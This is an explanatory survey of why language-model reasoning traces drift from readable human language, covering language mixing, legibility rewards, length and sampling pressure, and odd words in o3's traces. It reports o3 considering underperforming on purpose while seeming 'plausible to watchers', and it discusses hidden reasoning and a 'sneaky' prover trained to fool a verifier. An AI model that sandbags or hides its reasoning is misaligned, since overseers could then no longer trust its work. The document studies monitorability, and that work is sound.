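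Seeded iterated learning repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the game for a short time.
2. Have the teacher translate a set of French captions into English.
3. Train the student to imitate those translations for a limited number of steps, then start again.

The student learns from the teacher's output but never trains directly on the game's reward. Each student continues from the previous one, unlike the people in Kirby's chains, who were newcomers. Lu and colleagues chose this design to keep the progress already made.

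| Training | Change in German score | Change in English score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the game | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | None |

Limiting the length of the English messages reduced the drift under ordinary training, but the English score still fell by 6.0 points. Mixing human translations into the training could protect English slightly better than seeded iterated learning, but it lowered the German score by 0.9 to 3.6 points.

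The imitation step appears to have kept the English regular. In most rounds, a language model trained on human text assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary training partway through, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising, which suggests that the pressure towards drift had been present throughout.

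These were small translation networks from 2020, and the protection was incomplete. The students' English became more fluent but no clearer in meaning, since a separate model that matched captions to pictures did no better with it than before. Rare words still drifted. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported that the method also made the model assign lower probability to human-written text. They addressed this by adding training on human text.

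### Whose language a bottleneck preserves

A transmission bottleneck is a limit on how much of the teacher's behaviour reaches the student. To create one, Kirby and colleagues showed each person only 14 words, and Lu and colleagues stopped imitation early. Whether a bottleneck keeps language human-like depends on what the student expects before learning.

A short calculation makes this precise. Let $p(h)$ be the probability a learner gives to language $h$ in advance. The learner sees examples $d$, which a speaker of $h$ produces with probability $p(d \mid h)$, and then adopts a language $h'$ with probability $p(h' \mid d)$, following Bayes' rule. If the languages in a large number of chains already have the distribution $p(h)$, then in the next generation the share that uses $h'$ is

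$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d)\sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h').$$

Under mild conditions, a chain of learners approaches a distribution that no longer changes, whatever its starting point, so in the long run it reflects what the learners expected rather than what the first teacher said. Stroganov's self-written prompts, which kept returning to the same few values, resemble such a chain.

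The size of the bottleneck determines how quickly this happens. Suppose a student expects the word for subtraction to be "minus" with 99% probability and "marinade" with 1%. The teacher uses "marinade", but one example in ten is misleading. After one example, the student adopts "marinade" about 7.5% of the time. After ten, it does so about 99% of the time, and the odd usage lasts for more than 100 generations on average. A narrow bottleneck pulls language back towards the student's expectations, but it would erase a useful discovery just as fast. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simpler game, where students picked up more of the teacher's drift when they imitated its full output probabilities for many steps.

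A model trained on human text has mostly human expectations, which supports Pope's argument. But the calculation assumes that these expectations stay fixed. In seeded iterated learning, each student starts with the previous student's parameters, so an odd usage that is passed on once is more likely to be passed on again. Starting every student from the original base model would avoid this, but each student would have to relearn the skill.

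Machines may also find different things easy to learn than humans do. *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine* attributes the growth of structure in human chains to adaptation to human biases. For example, all four of Kirby's unfiltered chains lost their words for colour, while distinctions of shape and movement tended to survive. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) passed sequences along chains of people who had to recall them. The sequences came to resemble language statistically because people remember in chunks. A model with access to thousands of earlier tokens has less need for such chunks.

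*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study from 2026, finds that generations of networks trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured language instead of collapsing, provided the networks have more than one layer. Such structure would make the language easier for the next network to learn, but it need not match the structure of English.

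The expectations a base model learns from human text are probably weakest for rare words, because it has seen few examples of them. Lu and colleagues still found drift in rare words, and model collapse also begins with them. A chain of models could therefore keep ordinary English intact while losing the meaning of specialised terms, which technical arguments often depend on.

Tessler and colleagues recommend including people in the learning process, both to teach AI systems and to learn from them. DeepSeek did something similar with R1-Zero's traces, but people can play only a small part in such a process. R1-Zero wrote millions of answers during training, while DeepSeek's filtered and rewritten set contained only thousands.

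## Experiments on what makes reasoning traces drift

DeepSeek's language mixing came back even after training on readable traces, and the translation networks' English got worse as soon as the imitation step stopped. In both cases, something in the training pushed wording away from human usage. There are four plausible causes:

- Usefulness: the odd wording leads to more correct answers, so training favours it.
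- No penalty: under an outcome reward, odd habits can persist even if they do nothing.
- Brevity: a reward for short traces favours leaving words out.
- Noise: random sampling puts stray words into traces that end in correct answers, and training reinforces them along with everything else.

These causes should produce different experimental results. If odd wording is useful, removing it should lower accuracy. If it persists only because nothing penalises it, a small penalty should remove it with little loss of accuracy. Drift caused by pressure to be brief should appear when developers add a length penalty, and drift caused by noise should grow with the sampling temperature. The causes can also combine, since a missing penalty explains only why a habit survives, and something else must have started it.

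### Mixing Chinese and English

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the training stage at which language mixing appears. They gave models from two families the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. The models often mixed languages when the problems were in Chinese, but hardly ever when they were in English.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Chinese problems with mixed-language answers |
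|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human-approved responses | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, in a later version | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human-approved responses | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with a language reward | 27.1% |

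In both families, the models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers mixed languages more than the model trained on human-approved responses. Li and colleagues call the link to reinforcement learning preliminary, because the models also differ in other parts of their training. R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues suspect this is because their experiments always took the most probable token instead of sampling. If so, much of R1-Zero's mixing depended on random sampling.

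They also followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through reinforcement learning, this time on English problems.

| Training step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | No such responses |

Early in training, responses that mixed languages had the same kind of advantage that made the odd style spread in the earlier calculation. Li and colleagues conclude that this advantage drove the increase in mixing. By step 1,200 the advantage had reversed, but mixing still rose to 100%. The reversal could be chance, because the figures are consistent with a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint, and only nine of those would be in a single language at that step. The case is also unusual, because the larger models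 in the study almost never mixed languages on English problems.

Preventing a model from mixing languages tests more directly whether mixing is useful. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of the Chinese MATH500 problems when it could write freely. Blocking English words lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. But blocking English raised its accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance exam.

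Blocking can itself do harm, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because it forces the model to continue from words it would rarely write. A useful control would block the most probable word equally often without changing the language. When DeepSeek trained a small model with a language-consistency reward, its math performance hardly declined. A model that can adapt during training may lose much less than one that suddenly can't use half its vocabulary.

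Li and colleagues also compared answers with and without a language switch at individual points in a trace. Some switches occurred naturally, and the researchers forced others at points where both languages were likely. In the MATH500 test data, 79% of switches had no effect on whether the final answer was correct. Another 11% turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and 10% did the reverse. Most switches therefore fit the no-penalty explanation better than the usefulness one.

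The researchers then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict which switches would help. They used it to block harmful switches and force helpful ones. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the entrance exam. The exam result averages five tests of about 24 problems each, so the gain is less than one problem per test. This suggests some switches are useful, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned a good strategy for switching.

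Someone who knows both languages could read much of the mixed text. The model often used an English word where it was shorter or more precise, such as "undefined", which takes one token while the Chinese equivalents take two. It also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem. Bilingual people switch languages for similar reasons, so this kind of drift can make a trace harder for most readers to follow without making it less humanlike.

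### Choosing one language for a whole trace

In *x1* (2026), Ye, Feng and colleagues tested usefulness without reinforcement learning. Their method has three steps:

1. A model answers 200 questions and translates its own reasoning traces into 30 languages. Training on the translations teaches it to reason in a requested language.
2. For each of several thousand further questions, the model writes one trace in English and one in another language. The researchers keep the one that led to the better answer and discard ties.
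3. The original model trains on the winning traces, so that it learns which language to use for which question.

The gains in mathematics were small. On grade-school problems in ten languages, accuracy rose by 1.1 points for both the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and by 0.45 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about 45 countries and regions, the same three models gained 1.9, 3.3 and 0.7 points, respectively.

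Ye and colleagues also analyzed just the questions on which the model had changed its reasoning language. In grade-school mathematics, the net benefit of changing language shrank as models grew, because larger models reasoned about equally well in every language. On cultural questions, the benefit stayed roughly constant. Models that reasoned in a culture's own language recalled fewer facts about it, but a larger share of those facts were correct. For the largest model, that share rose from 45.8% before training to 56.7% after.

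If this pattern holds for still larger models, usefulness explains language switching less well in simple mathematics but still explains it well where knowledge is tied to a language. Neither result provides much evidence about mixing languages within a trace. In a separate analysis, answers with more mixing than before did slightly better than those with less, but this was only a correlation. On grade-school problems, the net gains were 0.26% and 0.21%.

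### When only the answer earns reward

Training can also undo a language habit that developers deliberately taught. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on reasoning traces in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The 4-billion-parameter model then wrote 59% to 97% of its reasoning steps in the question's language, depending on the language.

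The next stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The share fell to about 3% or less in all five languages as the model went back to reasoning in English. Its average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 20.6% to 32.9%. An English-speaking developer might see nothing wrong with these traces, although a Thai user could no longer read them.

A reward of 0.1 for using the right language, alongside 1 for a correct answer, restored the share in that language to between 90% and 97%, but average accuracy was 26.8%, about six points lower than without the language reward. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this loss by gradually raising the required share of steps from 10% to 95%. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 33.0% accuracy with nearly all of its reasoning in the right language. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 38.3%, compared with 40.0% when it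 was rewarded only for correct answers.

The gradual method also started from different fine-tuning data, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the comparison shows that an accuracy loss from a language reward doesn't prove that the forbidden language was necessary. Reasoning in English was the easiest way to get a correct answer, but the smaller model learned to do equally well without it.

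A crude language reward can also fail. Wang and colleagues reproduced M-Thinker, a method that checks the language of each response as a whole and adds a reward from a judge model for reasoning that agrees across languages. The trained models often mixed Chinese and English words into poor text in the target language, and this text still passed the language detector.

When the required share of target-language steps rose from 80% to 95%, the proportion of M-Thinker's answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the gradual method's fell from 37.9% to 34.3%. The whole-response check worked fairly well when it was the only addition to the accuracy reward, so the problem came from combining this coarse check with a reward that worked against it.

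### The cost of training for legibility

In an older experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used human readers to measure the loss of legibility. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, with a small KL penalty. The solutions grew longer as the models began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

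Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably with solutions from the start of training, but became slower and less accurate with later ones. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. The solutions were getting longer, so brevity can't explain this drift. Solving a problem in several ways may have helped the model's accuracy, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the unintelligible parts did.

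They then tried to preserve legibility by training against a smaller model:

1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

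By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those from the start, and the model had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

The reward may explain part of this tax. Any solution that the verifier rated below average scored −1, even if it was correct. If the helpful prover wrote a wrong solution that the verifier rated 0.2 above average, that solution scored only −0.2. A fairly convincing mistake could therefore score higher than a correct but unconvincing solution. The researchers tried a reward that put correctness first, but training worked less well with it.

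The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. This supports the idea that traces stay readable when a weaker model has to follow them, and that a verifier too similar to the prover is less effective at keeping them readable.

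*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a separate translator rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver doesn't change, so its accuracy doesn't fall. The paper reports clearer solutions but leaves tests with human readers to future work. Even if those tests go well, the method makes only the rewritten solution legible, not the solver's own reasoning trace.

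### Rewarding short traces

The 2026 report *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tested the effects of brevity and noise directly. It came from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The team started with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They then trained the models on mathematics problems with GRPO, varying one source of pressure at a time.

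For brevity, the team gave the 7-billion-parameter model a token budget and this reward:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{budget}} - n|.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the response, and $\alpha$ was usually 0.002. At that value, the penalty for missing the budget by 500 tokens equaled the reward for a correct answer.

The team hoped to produce compressed reasoning that the model could use but people couldn't read, but found no good example. In a short run, responses with a budget of 10 tokens shrank to about 270 tokens, and the model still answered 86.5% of the problems correctly. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned to hit the target exactly but mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In one trace, it wrongly stated twice that "the result is 14 meters" without working anything out.

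Another run lowered the budget gradually and allowed a margin of 50 tokens. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, and accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally legible. When pushed to be brief in these experiments, the model left out reasoning rather than inventing a shorthand for it.

A shorthand would help only if the model could reason in it, which researchers can test with ciphers. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "subtract" into "fhogenpg", which carries the same information but looks very different to a language model. They can compare how well a model translates such text with how well it solves problems while writing in it. If it translates well but reasons badly, its reasoning depends on familiar words, and the model would need a lot of practice with a private code before the code became useful.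 Compressed text is a different test, because removing words can lose information as well as make the text less familiar.

Pressure to write more can also make reasoning traces drift. A commenter on the SPAR report had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events, and its traces shrank because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. Penalizing traces outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens led to strange, rambling language. A looser range of 200 to 1,000 tokens did not, while a target near the original average of 1,600 produced complete gibberish. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model may produce nonsense when it has to write more than helps with the task.

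### Reinforcing random words

Sampling at a temperature of $T$ raises each token's odds relative to the most likely token to the power $1/T$. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens are each one hundred-millionth as likely as the obvious next word. The chance of drawing one of them is about 0.1% at a temperature of 1 and about 32% at 1.5.

The SPAR team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for variety. In several runs, accuracy held steady or improved while the traces filled with foreign words, fragments of computer code and other nonsense. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus prevented most of this. In a longer run on other problems, nonsense appeared even without the bonus. Some nonsense also remained when the team later sampled at a temperature of 1, so training had made the model more likely to produce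 it.

The nonsense did not seem to contribute to the reasoning. In one trace, the model correctly subtracted \$240 from \$800 and divided the result by \$80, with bursts of random tokens between the steps. When the team asked the model about the tokens, its replies didn't explain them. The team judged the nonsense's role mainly by reading traces rather than by removing it and measuring the effect.

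A word that has no effect on accuracy should become more or less frequent only by chance, so it is not obvious how training reinforces useless words. In the baker's problem, a stray word in a correct attempt receives the same score as the correct calculation, +1.73, while in a wrong attempt it receives −0.58. Wrong attempts are three times as common, so if the word doesn't affect accuracy, its scores cancel out on average.

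The SPAR team found some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", in many independent runs. Chance alone would probably favour different words in different runs, so the starting model probably makes some stray words more likely to take hold than others, or easier to ignore once they appear.

The team also tried a negative KL penalty, which rewards the model for moving away from its original wording. Many models solved the problem normally and then added long strings of repeated punctuation, an easy way to earn the reward without making the answer worse. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with the same penalty often stayed fully legible. Even a direct reward for being different didn't produce a useful code, and it produced little nonsense unless sampling generated some for training to reinforce.

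### Support for each cause

| Cause | Evidence so far | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Real for some language switches, but most switches change nothing | 32 billion parameters |
| No penalty | Wording drifts under outcome rewards, and added rewards can largely restore it | GPT-4 family for clarity, 8 billion parameters for language |
| Brevity | Lower accuracy, but no useful private code | 7 billion parameters |
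| Noise | Nonsense at unusually high temperatures | 1.5 billion parameters |

The missing penalty is the best-supported explanation for the drift, since it is present in several experiments with different models and kinds of text. It usually acts together with another cause. For instance, when the Qwen3 models returned to English, the change was useful as well as unpenalised.

The negative result on brevity is weak evidence about much larger models. The SPAR team trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, mostly on simple mathematics. At the team's usual settings, a run of 234 steps produced about 150,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A model might develop a useful code only with more practice, greater capability or problems on which saving tokens matters more.

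Noise could also become useful during a longer run. Another commenter on the SPAR report expected models to start using gibberish once it was in their context, because using it occasionally would earn more reward than never using it. Odd text might then matter at a late checkpoint but not at an early one from the same run. The SPAR team describes a suitable test, which is to train one copy of the original model on the strange traces and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted. If the first copy became more accurate than the second, the gibberish would be helping the model reach correct answers.

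## What the reasoning traces of released models look like

Released reasoning models have had far more reinforcement learning than the small models in the SPAR team's experiments, so they may show kinds of drift that those experiments missed. They are also harder to interpret, because developers rarely disclose the full training process and users don't always see the full trace. Anthropic, for instance, reported in its system card for Claude 4 that a summary replaced about 5% of the traces. (A system card is a developer's own report on how it tested a model.)

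### Fourteen models and one judge

Arun Jose made the broadest comparison in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). He gave 14 models the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, removing the answer choices to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's traces.

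GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the traces on a scale where higher numbers mean less legible text. A passage graded 3 contained some condensed phrases. Passages graded above 5 were hard to follow, and in those graded 8 the useful words were scattered among unrelated ones.

R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while the two models trained on R1's traces averaged about 3.3. The Claude models stayed legible, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. Since R1 and V3 come from the same base model, Jose concluded that reinforcement learning had probably caused the difference between them. Traces usually started out clear and became less legible, but the answers that followed were always legible. Harder questions led to less legible traces, even after Jose controlled for length.

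Jose then tested whether QwQ needed the illegible text. He cut each trace at the first passage graded 6 or higher, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer at once. Wrong answers rose by 36%. He got similar results when he graded passages of 500 characters instead of 5,000, a change that made it less likely he was discarding much legible text.

However, the cut removed everything after that point, including any clear reasoning. A model stopped mid-problem will often do worse even if the rest of its trace would have been gibberish. A fairer test would also cut fully legible traces at the same lengths and compare the drops in performance.

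Jose's other test did not have this problem. He sampled 100 attempts by QwQ at each question and checked whether legibility correlated with correctness. The correlation averaged 0.061, so legibility accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but chance would produce much of that spread. With 100 attempts per question and no true relationship, about a third of questions would show a correlation stronger than 0.1, positive or negative.

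The result counts against the idea that QwQ had found a private code better than English, but it doesn't rule out that the odd text helped a little. If a model produces strange wording mainly on attempts that are already going badly, the wording could help and still appear no more often in correct attempts.

### The same model on a different host

Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies running open models on their own servers. A badly configured server can damage a model's output even if the model's parameters are unchanged. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal, suspected that this had happened in Jose's examples, one of which reads "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

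In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist checked this by rerunning Jose's code with a different host. Both hosts appear to have used a version of R1 compressed to 8 bits per number, so compression probably doesn't explain the difference.

| R1 on the same science questions | Jose's host (Targon) | Second host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
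| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. GPT-4o flagged the worst of them for repetition and convoluted chemical names, which are ordinary faults.

If the first host had been running R1 properly and the second a weaker copy, the first should have answered more questions correctly. Instead, on the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the first host and 48% on the second. Choosing questions by their bad results on one host exaggerates this gap, because some of those results were bad luck, but the difference across all the questions doesn't have this problem.

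Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that his paper did not support some of the claims it made. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy before trusting its output. Other readers had also told him that GPT-4o gave poor grades to some legible but difficult reasoning. He still thought his QwQ results were interesting and probably less dependent on the host, though he wasn't confident of this.

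Nostalgebraist's rerun tested only R1, so it casts doubt on R1-Zero's score but doesn't provide a corrected one. DeepSeek's reports of mixed languages and poor formatting in R1-Zero don't depend on an outside host. R1 had been fine-tuned on readable traces, so its clean text on the second host doesn't show what the traces would look like without that step.

### The vocabulary of o3

The strangest published traces come from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, printed many of them in a study of scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. One passage reads, "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The same few words recur across many of o3's traces, unlike the random fragments Jose got from R1.

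A reader can work out what some of the words mean. In one trace, o3 considers giving poor predictions on purpose but aims to "appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" apparently means people who might check its work. Other words seem to have no meaning. In another trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, decides to step back, and then returns to the question in fairly clear English.

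The odd words are also common. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) cites counts for "marinade" from the scheming study. o3 used the word 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does when answering science questions, and 6,943 times as often in tests of its alignment. "Overshadow" appeared about 60,000 times as often as in web text. Ratios like these can be large simply because a word is normally rare. If people used "marinade" once in a million words, o3 would use it about once every 120 words on the science questions.

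These counts also answer the worry that researchers print only the worst examples. 1a3orn, another pseudonymous writer, at first suspected that readers were seeing perhaps one trace in a thousand, but withdrew this after a commenter pointed to the frequencies. However, the counts can't show whether a frequent word is a useful term, a verbal tic, or both at different points in a trace.

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the scheming study, later said that the long repetitive loops appeared almost entirely after safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on reasoning traces about its safety rules. He said that earlier versions of o3, after reinforcement learning for capability, had few such loops, but some words had already acquired new meanings. OpenAI's later study of reasoning about graders also describes new terms from the reinforcement learning stage. The loops and the shifts in meaning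 therefore probably have different causes, and only the shifts can count as evidence about outcome rewards.

### Foreign words, shorthand and jargon in later models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published extracts from the reasoning traces of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its reports, and these still contain the words "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5's traces also include long rows of dots. One reader noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so the model was probably not using them to count, unless the counting took place in text that METR had cut.

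According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens instead of one or two. This measure of language mixing misses words from French, Spanish and other languages written in Latin letters.

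Apollo Research reported that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, much like the language switches that Li, Xin and colleagues saw in Qwen models. The foreign words were also more common when the model's reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. A translation tool could help a reader follow the sensible substitutions, but not the loops.

1a3orn gave DeepSeek-V3.2 logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals and found that its sentences got shorter as each trace went on. The model dropped verbs, left out spaces after commas and abbreviated the animals' names. DeepSeek had trained it with a length penalty, so the obvious explanation is that the model had developed a compressed language to save tokens.

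The abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token for this model but "Dg" is two, and "Fish" also takes fewer tokens than "Fs". In one passage of 92 tokens, writing the names out in full reduced it to 89. 1a3orn concluded that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes. This is persuasive for the abbreviations but doesn't explain the missing verbs, which do make a trace shorter.

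A spelling mistake in one trace supports the same conclusion. The trace contained 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from text that people typed. Odd wording like this makes a trace harder to read, but it is a sign of human origin.

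Claude had long been the usual example of a strong model with clear traces, but its traces have also become harder to read. In its system card of June 2026, Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret than that of prior models", with more jargon. Mythos 5 was also the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and a model that can take on harder scientific and programming problems has more reason to use technical terms, so the change need not come from drift. Comparing old and new models on the same easy questions would separate a change in subject matter from a change in habits.

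Redwood Research noted a loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, but a trace can become harder to monitor without becoming harder to read.

### Six possible causes

The earlier experiments pointed to usefulness, missing penalties, brevity and noise as causes of drift. 1a3orn gives a longer list of possible causes, mainly to explain the strange words in traces like o3's, with predictions for each.

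| Proposed cause | How the words would arise | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | The model finds terms that help it think more efficiently | Removing the words greatly reduces accuracy |
| Spandrels | Useless words happen to appear in successful attempts and get rewarded too | Removing them costs little or nothing |
| Context refresh | Filler breaks up a repetitive line of thought | Words come in large blocks, and removing them does some harm |
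| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from people | Words are more common when people seem likely to check for bad behaviour |
| Natural drift | Nothing holds the language in place | Penalising odd wording costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | Words appear mostly on unusual questions |

"Spandrel" is an architectural term for the space beside an arch, which biologists borrowed for features that arise as by-products. An athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every match has acquired a habit in a similar way.

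The counts for "marinade" are evidence against obfuscation. If o3 used the word to hide its thoughts, it should use it more in tests of its alignment than in science questions, but it used it about 17% less. This is only one word, and a model could hide its reasoning in other ways. Still, 1a3orn sees no obvious way for training to teach a model to hide its reasoning if developers never reward or punish what the trace contains.

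The passage where o3 says it is going insane looks like a context refresh. Earlier text strongly influences what a model writes next, and the model has no way to discard it. A hundred tokens of nonsense might make the model less likely to continue a failed approach, much as a walk can help a person stop repeating one. If so, training would reinforce the nonsense even though it contains no reasoning. Models that can call outside tools have other ways to break a pattern, so 1a3orn would expect them to do this less.

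Jose favours a related idea called vestigial reasoning, in which the odd words began as accidents but became cues. The model has written a certain word before a useful step so often that the word now helps trigger the step. One reader of 1a3orn's list compared this to silently chanting "math math math" before thinking about mathematics. On this account, removing the words would reduce accuracy, but so would removing words that carried meaning, so a removal test alone can't distinguish cues from a language. Replacing each odd word consistently with an ordinary one and retraining the model would be more informative. If the old word was only a cue, the new one could work as well after some training, and the readable text would show how little reasoning the old word had contained.

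1a3orn also suggests checking word frequencies. In human languages, the $n$th most common word has a frequency close to

$$f(n) = \frac{C}{(n+b)^a},$$

where $a$ is usually near 1 and $b$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the text. If the odd words form a language, they should follow this pattern as well. Failing the test would count against a language, but passing it would prove little, since letters and spaces typed at random also produce "words" with roughly this distribution.

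1a3orn doubts that natural drift alone explains the unusual language in reasoning traces, because forcing a model to use ordinary language seems to reduce its accuracy somewhat. Experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues weaken that argument, because their 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy when the language requirement tightened gradually.

### Whether drift is the default

These observations have led to a long dispute among researchers who read many traces. Schoen argues that outcome rewards produce semantic drift, a gradual change in what words mean, unless developers take steps against it. He thinks that if a company's newest model writes clear, polished English in its trace, people should suspect that the company trained it to write that way, directly or by accident.

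He expects easy remedies for drift to exist, but he worries that companies may not use them carefully, and that a remedy could make traces look better without making them more accurate. He doesn't claim that models will invent a language from nothing.

nostalgebraist thinks that reward for correct answers puts little pressure on legibility either way at present. The result depends on the details of training and on the style a model starts with. By this account o3 is an outlier, since traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other families are far closer to ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3. 1a3orn agrees and goes further, treating o3's repetition as a defect that a better training process would remove while improving performance. OpenAI would then have every reason to get rid of it.

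If a model starts from ordinary text and is trained for a long time on outcome rewards with no attention to its wording, Schoen would expect words to change meaning in most runs. nostalgebraist would expect the results to vary, with many runs staying readable. 1a3orn would also expect the oddest traces to come from the less successful runs.

R1-Zero is the closest public case, and it offers some evidence for both sides. Its language mixing and poor formatting fit Schoen's view, but according to nostalgebraist, its traces are still much more legible than o3's, even those from before o3's safety training. The run is therefore evidence that some drift happens by default, but not drift as severe as o3's.

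Schoen also cites Meta's researchers on CWM, an open model for programming. They wrote that gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but could increase later once some gibberish attempts had succeeded and training had reinforced them. This was most noticeable on long software-engineering tasks. The observation comes from a much larger model and a different company, but agrees with the SPAR team's finding that rewards can reinforce nonsense. Nostalgebraist accepts it as some evidence that this happens. It doesn't explain why some companies' traces are so much clearer than others'.

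1a3orn also argues that people hardly ever invent a language to solve a problem that isn't about language. Lojban, a language designed to be unambiguous, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. Mathematicians do invent notation, but they add it to a language they already have. Critics replied that people mostly use language to talk to one another, which limits how far their words can change, while an outcome reward puts no such limit on a trace. They added that languages change gradually, so nobody has to decide to invent one. This reply answers the argument about invention well.

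The dispute is hard to settle mainly because outsiders don't know which models had training that affected their wording. nostalgebraist complained that Schoen's view seemed to fit any result, because an illegible model would confirm it and a legible one could always have had undisclosed training of this kind.

Some invented numbers show how far this complaint is fair. Suppose treated models are legible 90% of the time, whether or not drift is the default, and an untreated model has a 20% chance of staying legible if drift is the default and an 80% chance if it isn't. The table shows how strongly one observation should then favour one view over the other.

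| Share of models with treatment | A legible model favours "not the default" by | An illegible model favours "the default" by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Half | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.07 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

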